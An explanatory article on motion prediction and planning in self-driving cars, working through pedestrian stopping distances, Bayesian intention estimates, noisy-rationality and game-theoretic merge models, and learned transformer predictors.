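# How self-driving cars predict and plan around erratic pedestrians and hostile drivers

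## Predicting other road users: the task and its vocabulary

A self-driving car's software has to estimate what each *road user* around it (a pedestrian, cyclist, driver or other automated vehicle) will do over the next few seconds, which engineers call *motion prediction*. It then has to choose a speed and path for the car, which they call *motion planning*, before it can check the estimate. Both work fairly well around people who behave as most people do, but much less well around a pedestrian who runs out without looking, or a driver who has noticed that the car always gives way and takes advantage of it.

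### From sensing to control

For about two decades, most developers built self-driving software as a chain of separate parts, and the field still uses the vocabulary of that design. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the parts in order. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, collect raw data. A localisation step matches the data against a map to find the car's position. Perception software identifies the objects in the scene and estimates the position and speed of each. The *predictor* then forecasts each moving object's *trajectory*, its sequence of positions over the next several seconds. The *planner* uses these forecasts to choose the car's own trajectory, and control software turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

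*Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) divides planning into mission planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to stop, go or turn) and local planning (the exact smooth path). Behaviour planning determines whether the car yields to a pedestrian, and local planning determines how hard it brakes.

The car runs the chain repeatedly because the scene keeps changing. In the simulations of *RECAST* (2026), the planner produces a 4 s trajectory of 40 positions, 0.1 s apart, and does so 32 times in 16 s, so each plan is used for half a second before a new one replaces it. The simulated car in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gets a new plan every 0.53 s, while the software that keeps it on the plan runs 30 times a second. Predictors can run faster still. The one in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated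 Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the movements of people around a mobile robot 125 times a second. Frequent replanning limits the effect of many bad forecasts, since each one steers the car only briefly, but the car can't recover the road it has already used up.

Somebody standing at a kerb may wait or cross. A single forecast that averages the two would have the person stop halfway into the lane, which hardly anyone does. Predictors therefore commonly produce several distinct futures, called *modes*, and give each a probability. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change of mode, such as a driver cutting in or not, from the small continuous errors within one mode.

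The modes arise from differences in *intention*, an unobserved variable such as a person's goal, manoeuvre or driving style. A *belief* is a probability distribution over intentions, which the predictor updates by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. It multiplies the old probability of each intention by how likely the latest movement would be under that intention, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a predictor starts with 90% on "wait" and 10% on "cross", and the pedestrian then leans into the road. If 5% of people who mean to wait do this, and 60% of people who mean to cross, the products are 0.045 and 0.06, and the probability of "cross" rises to 57%.

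### When one network does the whole job

Modules developed separately often fit together badly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may be tuned for detection scores that have little to do with driving well, and that a predictor may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. In *end-to-end* learning, developers instead train the whole system together, using errors in the final driving to adjust every earlier stage. The best-known early versions turned camera images straight into steering commands. Many current ones keep recognisable internal stages and differ from the older modular systems mainly in how developers train them.

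The change has reached public roads. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that in 2024 Tesla replaced its chain, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the robotaxi company trains end to end, whose last stage predicts how other road users will move and generates the car's trajectories. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that this puts Waymo closer to its rivals than its reputation suggests. However, Waymo keeps an explicit list of objects inside the model and uses a separate onboard layer to check each proposed trajectory before the car follows it.

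Ilievski and colleagues distinguish predictors that are outside the planner, inside it, or implicit. With an implicit predictor, the system learns to anticipate other people while learning to drive, without producing an explicit forecast. It may well brake for a pedestrian in circumstances nobody thought to program. When it fails to brake, engineers have no forecast to inspect, so they cannot easily tell whether the network gave the pedestrian running out a tiny probability or never represented the possibility.

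Engineers can test the software in two ways. In an *open-loop test*, the software watches a recording and engineers score how closely its output matches what really happened. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a *closed-loop test*, the car's actions change what happens next, so a small planning error puts the car in a slightly wrong position, which changes its view of the scene, and the errors accumulate. Good open-loop scores are weak evidence of good closed-loop driving. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that the car's own current motion largely explains the usual open-loop distance scores, and that planners with strong open-loop results have still collided in interactive simulations.

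Many tests fall somewhere in between. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the car drives freely through a simulated scene while everyone else follows a recorded track, so a pedestrian does not react when the car brakes. In fully simulated scenes, the graphics can affect the results. The same planner in *RECAST* did better or worse depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the planner or the graphics.

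### A pedestrian at the kerb

A small worked scene shows how much depends on the forecast. A car drives at speed *v*, its brakes take effect after a delay *t*, and it then slows at a constant rate *a*. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s. It covers 6 m before the brakes act and 12 m while they act, so it stops in 18 m. At 8 m/s, the same car needs 4 m plus 5.3 m, or about 9.3 m.

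Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb, 3 m from the strip of road that the car will sweep, starts running towards it at 3 m/s when the car is 15 m away and travelling at 12 m/s. The pedestrian enters the car's path after 1 s. The car travels 6 m during the 0.5 s delay before it brakes, then slows at 6 m/s² over the remaining 9 m to √(12² − 2 × 6 × 9) = 6 m/s. It reaches the pedestrian's line 1.5 s after the first step, when the pedestrian has run 4.5 m and is 1.5 m into the path, so a car of ordinary width hits them at about 22 km/h.

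The same holds in principle for any starting distance under 18 m. The car is still moving when it reaches the person's path, so braking alone cannot avoid someone who is in the way. If the car was 16 m or more away, a runner who keeps going may just reach the far side in time, and a swerve may work if the next lane is empty.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) gives a walking speed of around 1.4 m/s for adults when nothing slows them. At that speed, the pedestrian needs 2.1 s to reach the car's path. A car that continues at 12 m/s covers more than 25 m in that time, so a car 5 m long that starts within 18 m passes completely before the walker arrives. If it starts farther away, it can stop, so the car always has a safe option against a walker. The runner arrives sooner, and the same car gets clear ahead only if it starts within 7 m. Between 7 m and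 18 m, it can neither stop short nor get past.

Slowing to 8 m/s shrinks that stretch so that it runs from 3 m to 9.3 m, and the car that hit the pedestrian from 15 m away now stops with more than 5 m to spare. But the car has to be doing 8 m/s already when the pedestrian takes the first step, so the planner must rely on a forecast and decide to slow down while the pedestrian is still standing there.

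### Erratic, misread and hostile road users

People run into roads for different reasons, and the reason matters for what the software should do about it.

*Erratic* road users depart from the predictor's assumptions without meaning harm, because they are distracted, drunk, mistaken or breaking a rule. Lu and colleagues give the mild example of somebody who suddenly stops to check a phone. No model of such behaviour will ever be complete, so a self-driving car should keep some probability on movements its model does not predict and leave enough room to react to them.

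Some road users look erratic only because the car lacks a fact. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a person who heads for a destination missing from the robot's list, or who steps around an obstacle the robot cannot see, such as a coffee spill on the floor. On a street, the missing fact might be a friend waving from the opposite pavement. The fault is in the car's model, so it helps if the car notices early that the model no longer predicts this person's movement well and relies on it less.

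A *hostile* road user deliberately tries to obstruct, exploit or harm the car. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, define a malicious driver as one who tries to make other vehicles crash while keeping their own out of the crash. They separate security from ordinary safety testing, which looks for faults that may come up in normal operation. Data on how often manoeuvres occur in normal traffic are of very little use for predicting a malicious driver, who may pick a manoeuvre precisely because the car handles it badly. A trick that works on one car is likely to work on every car running the same software, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues worry about drivers repeating the same abrupt cut-in worldwide.

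People can exploit an automated vehicle without malice. Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers cross repeatedly in front of a very slow automated vehicle carrying a human operator with a cut-off switch. The operator had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers who caused them all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator, and would have been less aggressive without the switch.

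The word *adversarial* can be confusing because it has a loose sense and a strict one. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, use it loosely for jaywalking and running red lights, which are usually just erratic. In the strict sense, an adversarial pedestrian is a testing device with no motives, whose behaviour an algorithm has chosen, in simulation or analysis, to be as bad as possible for the car.

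### Too little caution and too much

Learned predictors underestimate the probability of rare behaviour because their training data contain so little of it, as Zhao and Soatto explain. The planner then gives that behaviour too little weight, and the car passes a pedestrian at the kerb at 12 m/s, nearly always without incident. If one kerbside pedestrian in 100,000 runs out at the wrong moment, a single car may go years without meeting such a pedestrian, while a fleet that passes ten million kerbside pedestrians will meet about a hundred. The resulting collisions appear in simulation and in crash records from public roads.

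Planning for everything a person might do also fails. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once a scene becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, even though a safe path usually exists. The same failure in a car is *over-caution*, in which the car stops or crawls because its planner treats too many possible futures as dangerous.

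A robot can freeze in a crowd because its uncertainty about each person's position grows with every second of lookahead, until the possible positions fill the room. Sharper forecasts help in a sparse crowd, but Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even when it predicts each person's trajectory exactly. If people are walking shoulder to shoulder in a row, a planner that takes their paths as fixed will find no gap, although real people would make room. Over 488 runs in a busy university dining hall, a planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's best method, which modelled it. In one case a robot ran into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

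Stopping can also cause problems. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reconstructs an incident in Austin, Texas, in which a commercial automated vehicle halted near an emergency scene and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders moved it by hand. Soni and Fox argue that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of a vehicle that always yields, so a cautious rule can increase the behaviour it guards against.

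Even under the moderate policy, a car that slows from 12 m/s to 8 m/s for every occupied kerb takes 12.5 s to cover 100 m of busy street instead of 8.3 s, and it can still hit a runner who starts from the wrong spot. Fisac and colleagues have designers make this trade-off openly by setting the highest collision probability they will accept in a plan. The team used 1% for a small quadcopter that flew at up to 0.25 m/s near one walking person. A car that accepted a 1% risk at every kerb would hit somebody about once in every hundred kerbs on average.

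## Inferring what a road user wants and how they will react

A self-driving car's cameras and lidar can record a pedestrian's lean, glance or change of pace at the kerb. The predictor has to infer from these cues whether the pedestrian intends to cross, then use that intention to predict the next few seconds of movement. Both steps need a model of how intentions lead to movements, and much of the disagreement among researchers concerns that model.

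### Intention as a hidden variable

A predictor's possible intentions for a pedestrian might include crossing to the opposite pavement and walking to a bus stop further along. In *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2020) consider three intentions for each nearby driver (keep lane, change left, change right) and track the probability of each using differences in speed and the distances to the vehicles in front and behind. Other predictors infer a driving style, such as a number for how much the driver favours progress over comfort. Zhang and colleagues warn that a planner can underestimate risk when the first guess about intentions is wrong, because the few futures it simulates may leave out the dangerous one.

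Intentions also change. NC State's *Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes* (2025) defines a pedestrian's "situated intent" as the intention to cross the car's path before the car gets there, in a changing situation. Seventy-five people watched videos from a set of 210, filmed from the driver's position, and reported each time their estimate of the pedestrian's intent changed. For one pedestrian standing between two lanes, the estimate goes from "not sure" to "not cross", then to "cross", and back to "not cross" as the pedestrian runs to the far side of the road.

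In symbols, the Bayesian update of a belief is

b′(z) = P(o | z) · b(z) / Σ P(o | z′) · b(z′)

Here b(z) is the old probability of intention z, P(o | z) is how often people with that intention make the movement o, and the sum runs over every intention on the list. When the kerbside pedestrian leaned into the road, the probability of "cross" rose from 10% to 57%. Two further movements, with invented but plausible values of P(o | z), lower it again.

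| What the pedestrian does | Share of waiters who do it | Share of crossers who do it | Probability of "cross" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans into the road | 5% | 60% | 57% |
| Looks at the car and keeps looking | 50% | 30% | 44% |
| Shifts weight back from the edge | 40% | 5% | 9% |

If the pedestrian's last movement had been to put a foot off the kerb, as perhaps 1% of people waiting and 70% of people about to cross do, the probability of crossing would have risen to 98%.

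The rule assumes that each observation is new evidence. But a predictor that runs ten times a second records a half-second lean as five observations. If the software counts all five in full, the probability of "cross" jumps from 10% to above 99.99%. Engineers have to discount such repeats to keep weak evidence from producing near-certainty.

A long wait causes the opposite problem. Suppose that in any given second, 95% of people who intend to wait stand still, as do 40% of those who intend to cross. After someone has stood still for ten seconds, the probability of "cross" has fallen from 10% to about 0.002%, and a lean then raises it only to 0.02%. But somebody who has waited ten seconds may well lose patience. If the predictor adds a 2% chance each second that a person who intends to wait decides to cross, the probability settles at about 1.5% instead, and the same lean raises it to 30%.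 This fix doesn't help with an intention missing from the predictor's list, because its probability starts at zero and stays there.

### Noisy rationality

The shares in the table have to come from somewhere. Engineers could count them in recordings, but no recording covers every combination of gap, speed and street, so many predictors calculate them from a theory of choice. The theory gives each action a value to the person concerned and makes better actions more likely:

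P(a | z) = exp(β · Q(a, z)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, z))

Q(a, z) is the value of action a to a person with intention z, and the sum runs over all the actions open to them. Researchers call this the *Boltzmann* model, or describe the person as *noisily rational*. The number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

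Suppose a pedestrian wants to reach the far pavement. Waiting for the car to pass is worth −3 to them and going now is worth −5, mostly because the car is close. The chance that they go now is 50% at β = 0, 12% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 3. If the car brakes and the value of going now improves to −2, the chance at β = 1 rises to 73%. The car's braking has changed the forecast, and real pedestrians do respond to how a car moves. *Social-aware autonomous vehicle-pedestrian coupled decision-making and behavior planning* (Dang, 2026) linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator in virtual reality and found that the vehicle's distance along the road and its acceleration had the most influence on whether people crossed.

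The predictions depend only on the product of β and the values, so doubling every value and halving β leaves them unchanged. Nobody can therefore infer how rational a person is from their choices without first fixing the scale of the values. Some researchers set β to 1, so the scale of the values also reflects how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues instead hold the values fixed and keep updating β as a measure of how well the model fits the person.

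### Learning values from recorded driving

*Inverse reinforcement learning* recovers the values from what people did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. The inverse problem starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, set out a typical version, in which a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features:

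R = θ₁·φ(speed) + θ₂·φ(lane) + θ₃·φ(road edge) + θ₄·φ(other vehicle)

Engineers design the features φ beforehand. The speed feature, for example, is the squared difference between the driver's speed and their desired speed, and another feature grows as another vehicle gets closer. The weights θ differ from driver to driver and have to be inferred from the recorded driving.

The software starts with a guess at the weights and uses the Boltzmann formula to calculate how probable the recorded drive was among the drives the person could have made. It then adjusts each weight to make the recorded drive more probable. In the "maximum entropy" form, the adjustment is proportional to the amount of a feature in the recording minus its average amount in the drives that the current weights predict. If real drivers stay further from other vehicles than the model predicts, the penalty for closeness goes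 up. Fitting stops when the recorded and predicted amounts match.

Fitting a reward function to recorded driving can only identify motives that researchers have included as features. Siebinga and colleagues, who used drone recordings of German motorways, had to leave out every lane change to the right. German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward had no feature for that rule. Courtesy may also belong in the reward. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which the fit got worse when the researchers removed the feature for how much a driver's manoeuvre slows other people down.

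### A merge that depends on the other driver

A forecast made before the car chooses its own movement assumes that other people will behave as if the car were not there. This assumption is nearly true for a driver two lanes away but false in a merge, where both drivers influence and respond to each other, as *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* stresses. *Game-theoretic* planners therefore choose the car's movement and forecast the response together.

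In a leader–follower or *Stackelberg* game, the car moves first and the other driver picks the best reply. Write u₁ for the car's movement, u₂ for the other driver's, and R₁ and R₂ for their rewards:

u₂*(u₁) = the u₂ that maximises R₂(u₁, u₂)

u₁* = the u₁ that maximises R₁(u₁, u₂*(u₁))

Suppose the car is on a slip road at 10 m/s (36 km/h), beside dense traffic moving at the same speed. It is planning to merge in front of a driver who is 4 m behind its rear bumper. Changing lane takes 4 s, and the car's side enters the other lane after 1.5 s. A planner that assumes the other driver will keep a constant speed predicts that the gap will stay at 4 m, so it doesn't merge and the car gets stuck at the end of the slip road.

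The Stackelberg planner, by contrast, chooses to change lanes. Suppose the other driver's penalty is 2 for easing off and 50 for a crash. If the car moves over, the driver's best response is to ease off. The car's own penalty is 1 for merging in front of a driver who eases off and 10 for getting stuck, so merging is the better choice. If the driver does slow at 1 m/s², the gap has grown to 12 m by the end of the lane change and both cars continue.

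The same manoeuvre causes a collision if the driver instead speeds up at 1 m/s², perhaps because they have learned that automated cars back down. The two collide after 2.8 s, when the driver's front bumper is level with the automated car's rear bumper and the automated car is partly in the driver's lane. If the driver is looking at a phone and holds their speed, the automated car ends up 0.4 s ahead of them. If it then has to brake at 3 m/s² for the traffic ahead, the driver has 1.6 s before hitting it.

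The planner can tell these drivers apart only by watching the gap. After 1 s, the gap to the driver who is speeding up is 1 m smaller than the gap to the one who is easing off. After 2 s the difference is an obvious 4 m, but by then the side of the car has been in the other lane for half a second. Some planners therefore choose movements partly to reveal the human driver's internal state. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that combines such movements with the Stackelberg game.

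Other researchers doubt the premise that the car leads and the human follows. Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, object that a pure follower accommodates everything the car does, never tries to influence it, and must predict it accurately. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, object that the two drivers must already agree on who leads, with no means of settling it. Order of arrival may decide this at a four-way stop, but nothing does on a slip road.

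### Selfish and considerate drivers

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) models the interaction between drivers without a leader. Each driver picks the best reply to the other's movement, and both keep readjusting until neither can gain by changing, a point called a *Nash equilibrium*. Working through the rounds one by one may take too long on the road, so the paper rewrites the drivers' linked problems as a single optimisation that a standard solver can handle.

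Their larger change is to the reward. Psychologists measure a person's *social value orientation*, the weight they give to somebody else's outcome relative to their own, as an angle φ. Schwarting and colleagues put it straight into the driver's utility:

g₁ = cos(φ₁) · r₁ + sin(φ₁) · r₂

Here r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ is the other party's. An egoist, or individualist, has an angle φ near 0° and ignores the other party's reward. A prosocial driver (45°) weighs both rewards equally, an altruist (90°) cares only about the other party's, and a competitive driver (−45°) gains from the other's loss. In laboratory studies, about 40% of people are individualists and about 50% are prosocial.

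On the slip road, easing off leaves the other driver 2 worse off and the car 9 better off, because the car can merge smoothly instead of getting stuck. The driver weights their own loss by cos φ and the car's gain by sin φ. Before the car starts to force its way in, they make room if 9 · sin φ exceeds 2 · cos φ, which happens when φ is above about 12.5°. A prosocial driver therefore makes room unprompted, while an egoist does so only to avoid a crash.

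The car estimates φ by generating the trajectory that each candidate angle would produce and finding which comes closest to the real one. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on a US motorway, using rewards they had learned from the same body of recordings. Modelling the drivers as egoists in a game cut the squared position error by 5%, compared with a baseline that treated other vehicles as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Giving each driver the single angle that fitted best cut the error by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the merge cut it by 25%. A 25% cut in squared error is a cut of about 13% in distance, which is a modest improvement.

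The angle also changed more than a personality trait should. In one merge, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic at 2 s, prosocial at 5 s while dropping back, and egoistic again after the other car had merged. In a simulated merge, the estimate was vague and inaccurate until the two vehicles were already interacting strongly, and only then settled on the true angle. The car therefore gets its best information about a driver during the negotiation, when it has the least room to change its plan.

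*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both parties, so it is unclear whether the formula should count it as one's own reward or the other's. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies the same formula to a car meeting a pedestrian. It limits the car's angle to between 0° and 90° so that the car will yield when it has to, and notes that Nash equilibria take a long time to compute.

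### How many steps ahead people reason

Equilibrium also requires a lot of reasoning from the humans, who must think through an endless chain of replies. *Level-k* models limit the chain to a fixed number of steps. A level-0 driver does not reason about others at all, a level-1 driver assumes everybody else is level 0, and a level-2 driver assumes everybody else is level 1. In *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019), a level-0 driver treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles. This driver in effect expects them to give way, and so seems aggressive. A level-1 driver expects this aggression and drives cautiously.

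Dai and colleagues combine these levels with the Boltzmann formula, giving each driver a hidden level (1 or 2) and a hidden rationality, the same quantity as β. The car holds a belief over both and searches possible futures four steps ahead. Its reward includes a bonus for learning, equal to the expected drop in the belief's uncertainty. For example, going from 50–50 to 90–10 between two levels removes about half a bit of uncertainty. One of the car's five actions is to edge 0.5 m towards the target lane, which can prompt a reaction that helps the car infer the other driver's level and rationality. The paper calls this active learning.

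In the simulated test, a stopped vehicle 100 m ahead forced the car to move into a lane of traffic. The other drivers did not follow the level-k model, and in half the runs they yielded when the car came close. The comparison planner used a neural network to forecast the other vehicles' motion and planned around the forecasts. Each row of results averages 50 runs.

| Vehicles in the target lane | Planner | Time to merge | Collisions | Failed to merge in time |
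|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dai and colleagues | 5.5 s | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | Comparison | 20.1 s | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Dai and colleagues | 7.5 s | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | Comparison | 24.7 s | 2% | 0% |
| 6 | Dai and colleagues | 10.2 s | 8% | 6% |
| 6 | Comparison | 31.5 s | 4% | 16% |

Without the learning bonus, the same planner took 1.5 to 2.4 s longer to merge and collided in 6%, 12% and 12% of runs. The bonus made this difference even though it improved the car's belief only modestly. The car favoured the right level in 83–88% of trials with the bonus and 79–81% without it.

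But the planner that waited was safer in all three settings. With 50 runs per row, crash rates of 8% and 4% represent four crashes and two, too few to measure the gap precisely. Either rate would be intolerable on a road. Dai and colleagues suggest adding an explicit limit on collision probability, or a lower-level controller that blocks any plan leading to a crash.

Sankar and Han start from the other end, with a margin for error that shrinks as the car gets to know a driver. The planner assumes that every vehicle may deviate from its predicted position by anything in a set of errors, and picks the action whose worst case is best. The set has two parts:

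W = W_m ⊕ P(level 0) · W_d

W_m covers errors from the simplified physics, W_d covers uncertainty about the driver, and ⊕ adds every error in one set to every error in the other. If W_m is ±0.5 m and W_d is ±2 m, the margin is ±2.5 m around a driver who is certainly aggressive and ±1 m around one with a 25% chance of being aggressive. The car initially treats every driver as certainly aggressive.

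At each step the planner adds a fixed amount to the probability of the level whose predicted action came closer to the real one, then rescales, instead of applying Bayes' rule. The size of the update therefore doesn't depend on how strongly the action favors one level over the other. With an increment of 0.1, a perfectly cautious driver would need eight steps, or 4 s at Sankar and Han's half-second intervals, to bring the probability of "aggressive" below one half. When both levels predict the same action, the belief does not change.

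In simulated lane changes on a three-lane motorway, a planner with no margin collided in 21% of runs and completed the change in 78%. Keeping the full margin throughout cut collisions to 1% but also lowered completions to 75%. With the shrinking margin, the planner collided in 2% of runs and completed the change in 93%. This result is encouraging but seriously limited, because every simulated human was a cautious level-1 driver, so shrinking the margin was always the right choice. The experiment did not include drivers who behaved cautiously for three seconds and then did something else, when a smaller margin would be more dangerous.

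Newer planners keep this outline and change what they infer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, replace the perfect best reply with a gradual drift towards whichever option is doing better:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(E₁ − E₂)

Here p is the probability that the car yields, and E₁ and E₂ are its expected payoffs from yielding and from merging. The other driver is modeled with a matching equation, in which the payoff gives weight ω to progress and 1 − ω to comfort. The car starts with ω at 0.5 and narrows the range of possible values whenever the driver's reaction contradicts its prediction. In one simulated merge, the car sped up at about 2 s to test the driver behind the gap, who accelerated half a second later. The car gave up on that gap and merged in front of a more patient driver further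 back. When every driver on the main road was aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could merge.

Liu and colleagues' planner and a Nash planner had no collisions over 100 runs, while a Stackelberg planner had one and a fourth game-based planner had six. Liu's planner assumes that a driver's style never changes, which was true of the simulated drivers. The drivers Schwarting and colleagues recorded would be a harder test, because their apparent style shifted within a few seconds.

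Dang applies a similar mixture of reasoning levels, bounded rationality and belief updating to a car meeting a single pedestrian. Three simulated encounters start the same way, with the pedestrian almost still and the car travelling at 9.3 m/s. When the pedestrian stays put, the car is travelling at 8.6 m/s after 3.2 s. When the pedestrian sets off at 1.2 m/s and keeps going, the car brakes to about 2 m/s within 4.8 s. In the third, the pedestrian sets off and then slows, and the car slows only to 6.6 m/s.

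### When people are not noisy optimisers

All these planners use the Boltzmann model of human error, which critics think is wrong. It assumes that people make a mistake less often the worse its consequences are. Suppose a driver picks an option worth 1 less than the best about 20% of the time. This gives a β of about 1.4, at which the driver would pick an option worth 10 less about once in a million times. But a driver who spends 1% of the time looking at a phone will miss a braking vehicle about once in a hundred occasions, however bad the outcome, because they never compared the options. The model therefore underestimates the worst mistakes by a factor of ten thousand. It also fails to account for attitudes to risk and habit. Two pedestrians may judge a gap in traffic equally safe and only one of them cross, and a commuter may cross at the same spot every morning without weighing the alternatives.

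Engineers can always lower β until the model allows for such behaviour. Sarkar and colleagues object that a low β could then mean that a person is indifferent between options, that they are torn between several aims, or that the model itself is wrong. The car should respond differently in each case. For example, it can safely nudge an indifferent driver, but not one who hasn't seen it.

Siebinga and colleagues tested a noisy-optimiser model under very favourable conditions. They fitted a separate reward to each recorded lane change, then put the simulated driver back in the same scene with perfect knowledge of how every surrounding vehicle would move. Fitting failed for 41% of the 5,581 lane changes, apparently because the fitting software kept moving towards rewards for departing from the driver's preferred speed. Of the remaining 3,279 simulated drivers, 40% changed lane as the human had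 done, 18% stayed behind the vehicle in front, 27% crashed and 15% left the road.

The model looked only a fifth of a second ahead, which may explain some of the crashes, and a better-built version should do better. Still, the test shows that a model with a plausible reward and a successful fit can drive badly. Siebinga and colleagues knew of no planner built on such a model whose designers had checked the model against real traffic in this way.

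One way to address this is to add the missing psychology to the model. Sarkar and colleagues give each driver a *safety aspiration*, a threshold between −1 and 1, and the driver compares options by progress only once they are safe enough. An accommodating driver waits as long as waiting is safe enough, while a non-accommodating driver goes as long as going is safe enough. Each time a driver waits or goes, an observer can narrow the range of possible values for that driver's threshold. The car can therefore estimate boldness as a stable trait, whereas the Boltzmann model would treat it as noise.

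*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) goes much further in simulating how a driver perceives and reacts. Several members of the team work at Waymo. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience and has little to do with Dai and colleagues' active learning. In this theory, people choose actions that keep their experience close to what they expect and prefer, and they also place some value on finding things out. The simulated driver sees only how large another vehicle looks and how fast that apparent size is growing, and misses growth below a threshold. It expects others to follow the rules until they visibly stop doing so. It sticks to its current plan until enough surprise has built up, then considers a limited number of new ones. Moving its foot between the pedals takes 0.2 s.

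In one run the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and the simulated driver starts slowing 1.4 s later. It takes 0.6 s to perceive the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough evidence to abandon its old plan, and 0.2 s to change pedals. Across 896 runs, its response times followed the trend in a published meta-analysis of human drivers. A second test copied a simulator study in which an oncoming vehicle swerves into the participant's lane. When the vehicle came straight at them, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. With ten times as many candidate plans, the model crashed in 52%, which suggests that limited thinking time explains part of the human failure. Trust in the rules explains another part, because the simulated driver expected the oncoming vehicle to return to its own lane and steered accordingly.

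The researchers set the parameters by hand on these two scenarios and kept them for a third, in which a vehicle turns into the driver's path without yielding. The model again came close to what human participants did, which is good evidence that it captures more than the cases it was tuned on. It did not reproduce some details, such as how steering times vary with the angle of the swerve. The researchers also wrote the relevant traffic norms into each scenario separately, and the other vehicle never reacted to the driver. The study covers only people who are watching the road when something goes wrong, not drivers distracted by their phones.

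Even so, a merging car needs to account for response times, which a game model leaves out. In the earlier example, a driver holds their speed 4 m behind the car when it has to brake at 3 m/s². If the driver responds after 1 s, roughly as the simulated driver did at short distances, they can avoid the car by braking at about 5 m/s², which is hard but feasible on a dry road. If they respond after 1.4 s, they would need to brake at more than 11 m/s², which is beyond ordinary tyres. A planner that models people as responding instantly and optimally would treat both cases the same.

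## Learned predictors and the behaviour they rarely see

Most current predictors learn from recorded scenes, whereas the models in the previous section start from assumptions about what people want. Engineers train a neural network on a very large number of these recordings until it can predict how a new scene will continue from its last few seconds. They don't have to write a reward function for roundabouts or crowded crossings. But the network can learn only from what the recordings contain, and hardly any of the recorded pedestrians run into the road.

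### From one scene to several futures

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor built at Waymo. It takes in the road, as short line segments with a position, direction and type; the recent states of the traffic lights; and the position, heading, speed and size of each road user over the past 5 s. An encoder turns each item into a vector, or list of numbers. The encoder is a transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots. It repeatedly updates each vector with information from the others, using weights learned in training, so a pedestrian's vector can come to reflect the zebra crossing in front of them and the van that is slowing down.

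A decoder then builds the future step by step, much as a language model produces text. It has a fixed vocabulary of *motion tokens*, each standing for a small displacement. At every half-second step it calculates a probability for each token, draws one token for each of eight road users, and adds the results to its input for the next step:

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = p(A₁ | S) · p(A₂ | A₁, S) · … · p(A_T | A₁, …, A_T₋₁, S)

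S is the scene, and A_t is the set of tokens for all eight road users at step t. After 22 steps, the network has produced one possible 11-second future.

Some predictors sample road users' movements *jointly*. The movements in each sample are consistent with each other because each road user's next motion token depends on what the others have just done. Other predictors forecast each road user separately. If one of these gives two merging drivers a 50% chance each of going first, a planner that treats the two forecasts as independent will expect both to go first a quarter of the time.

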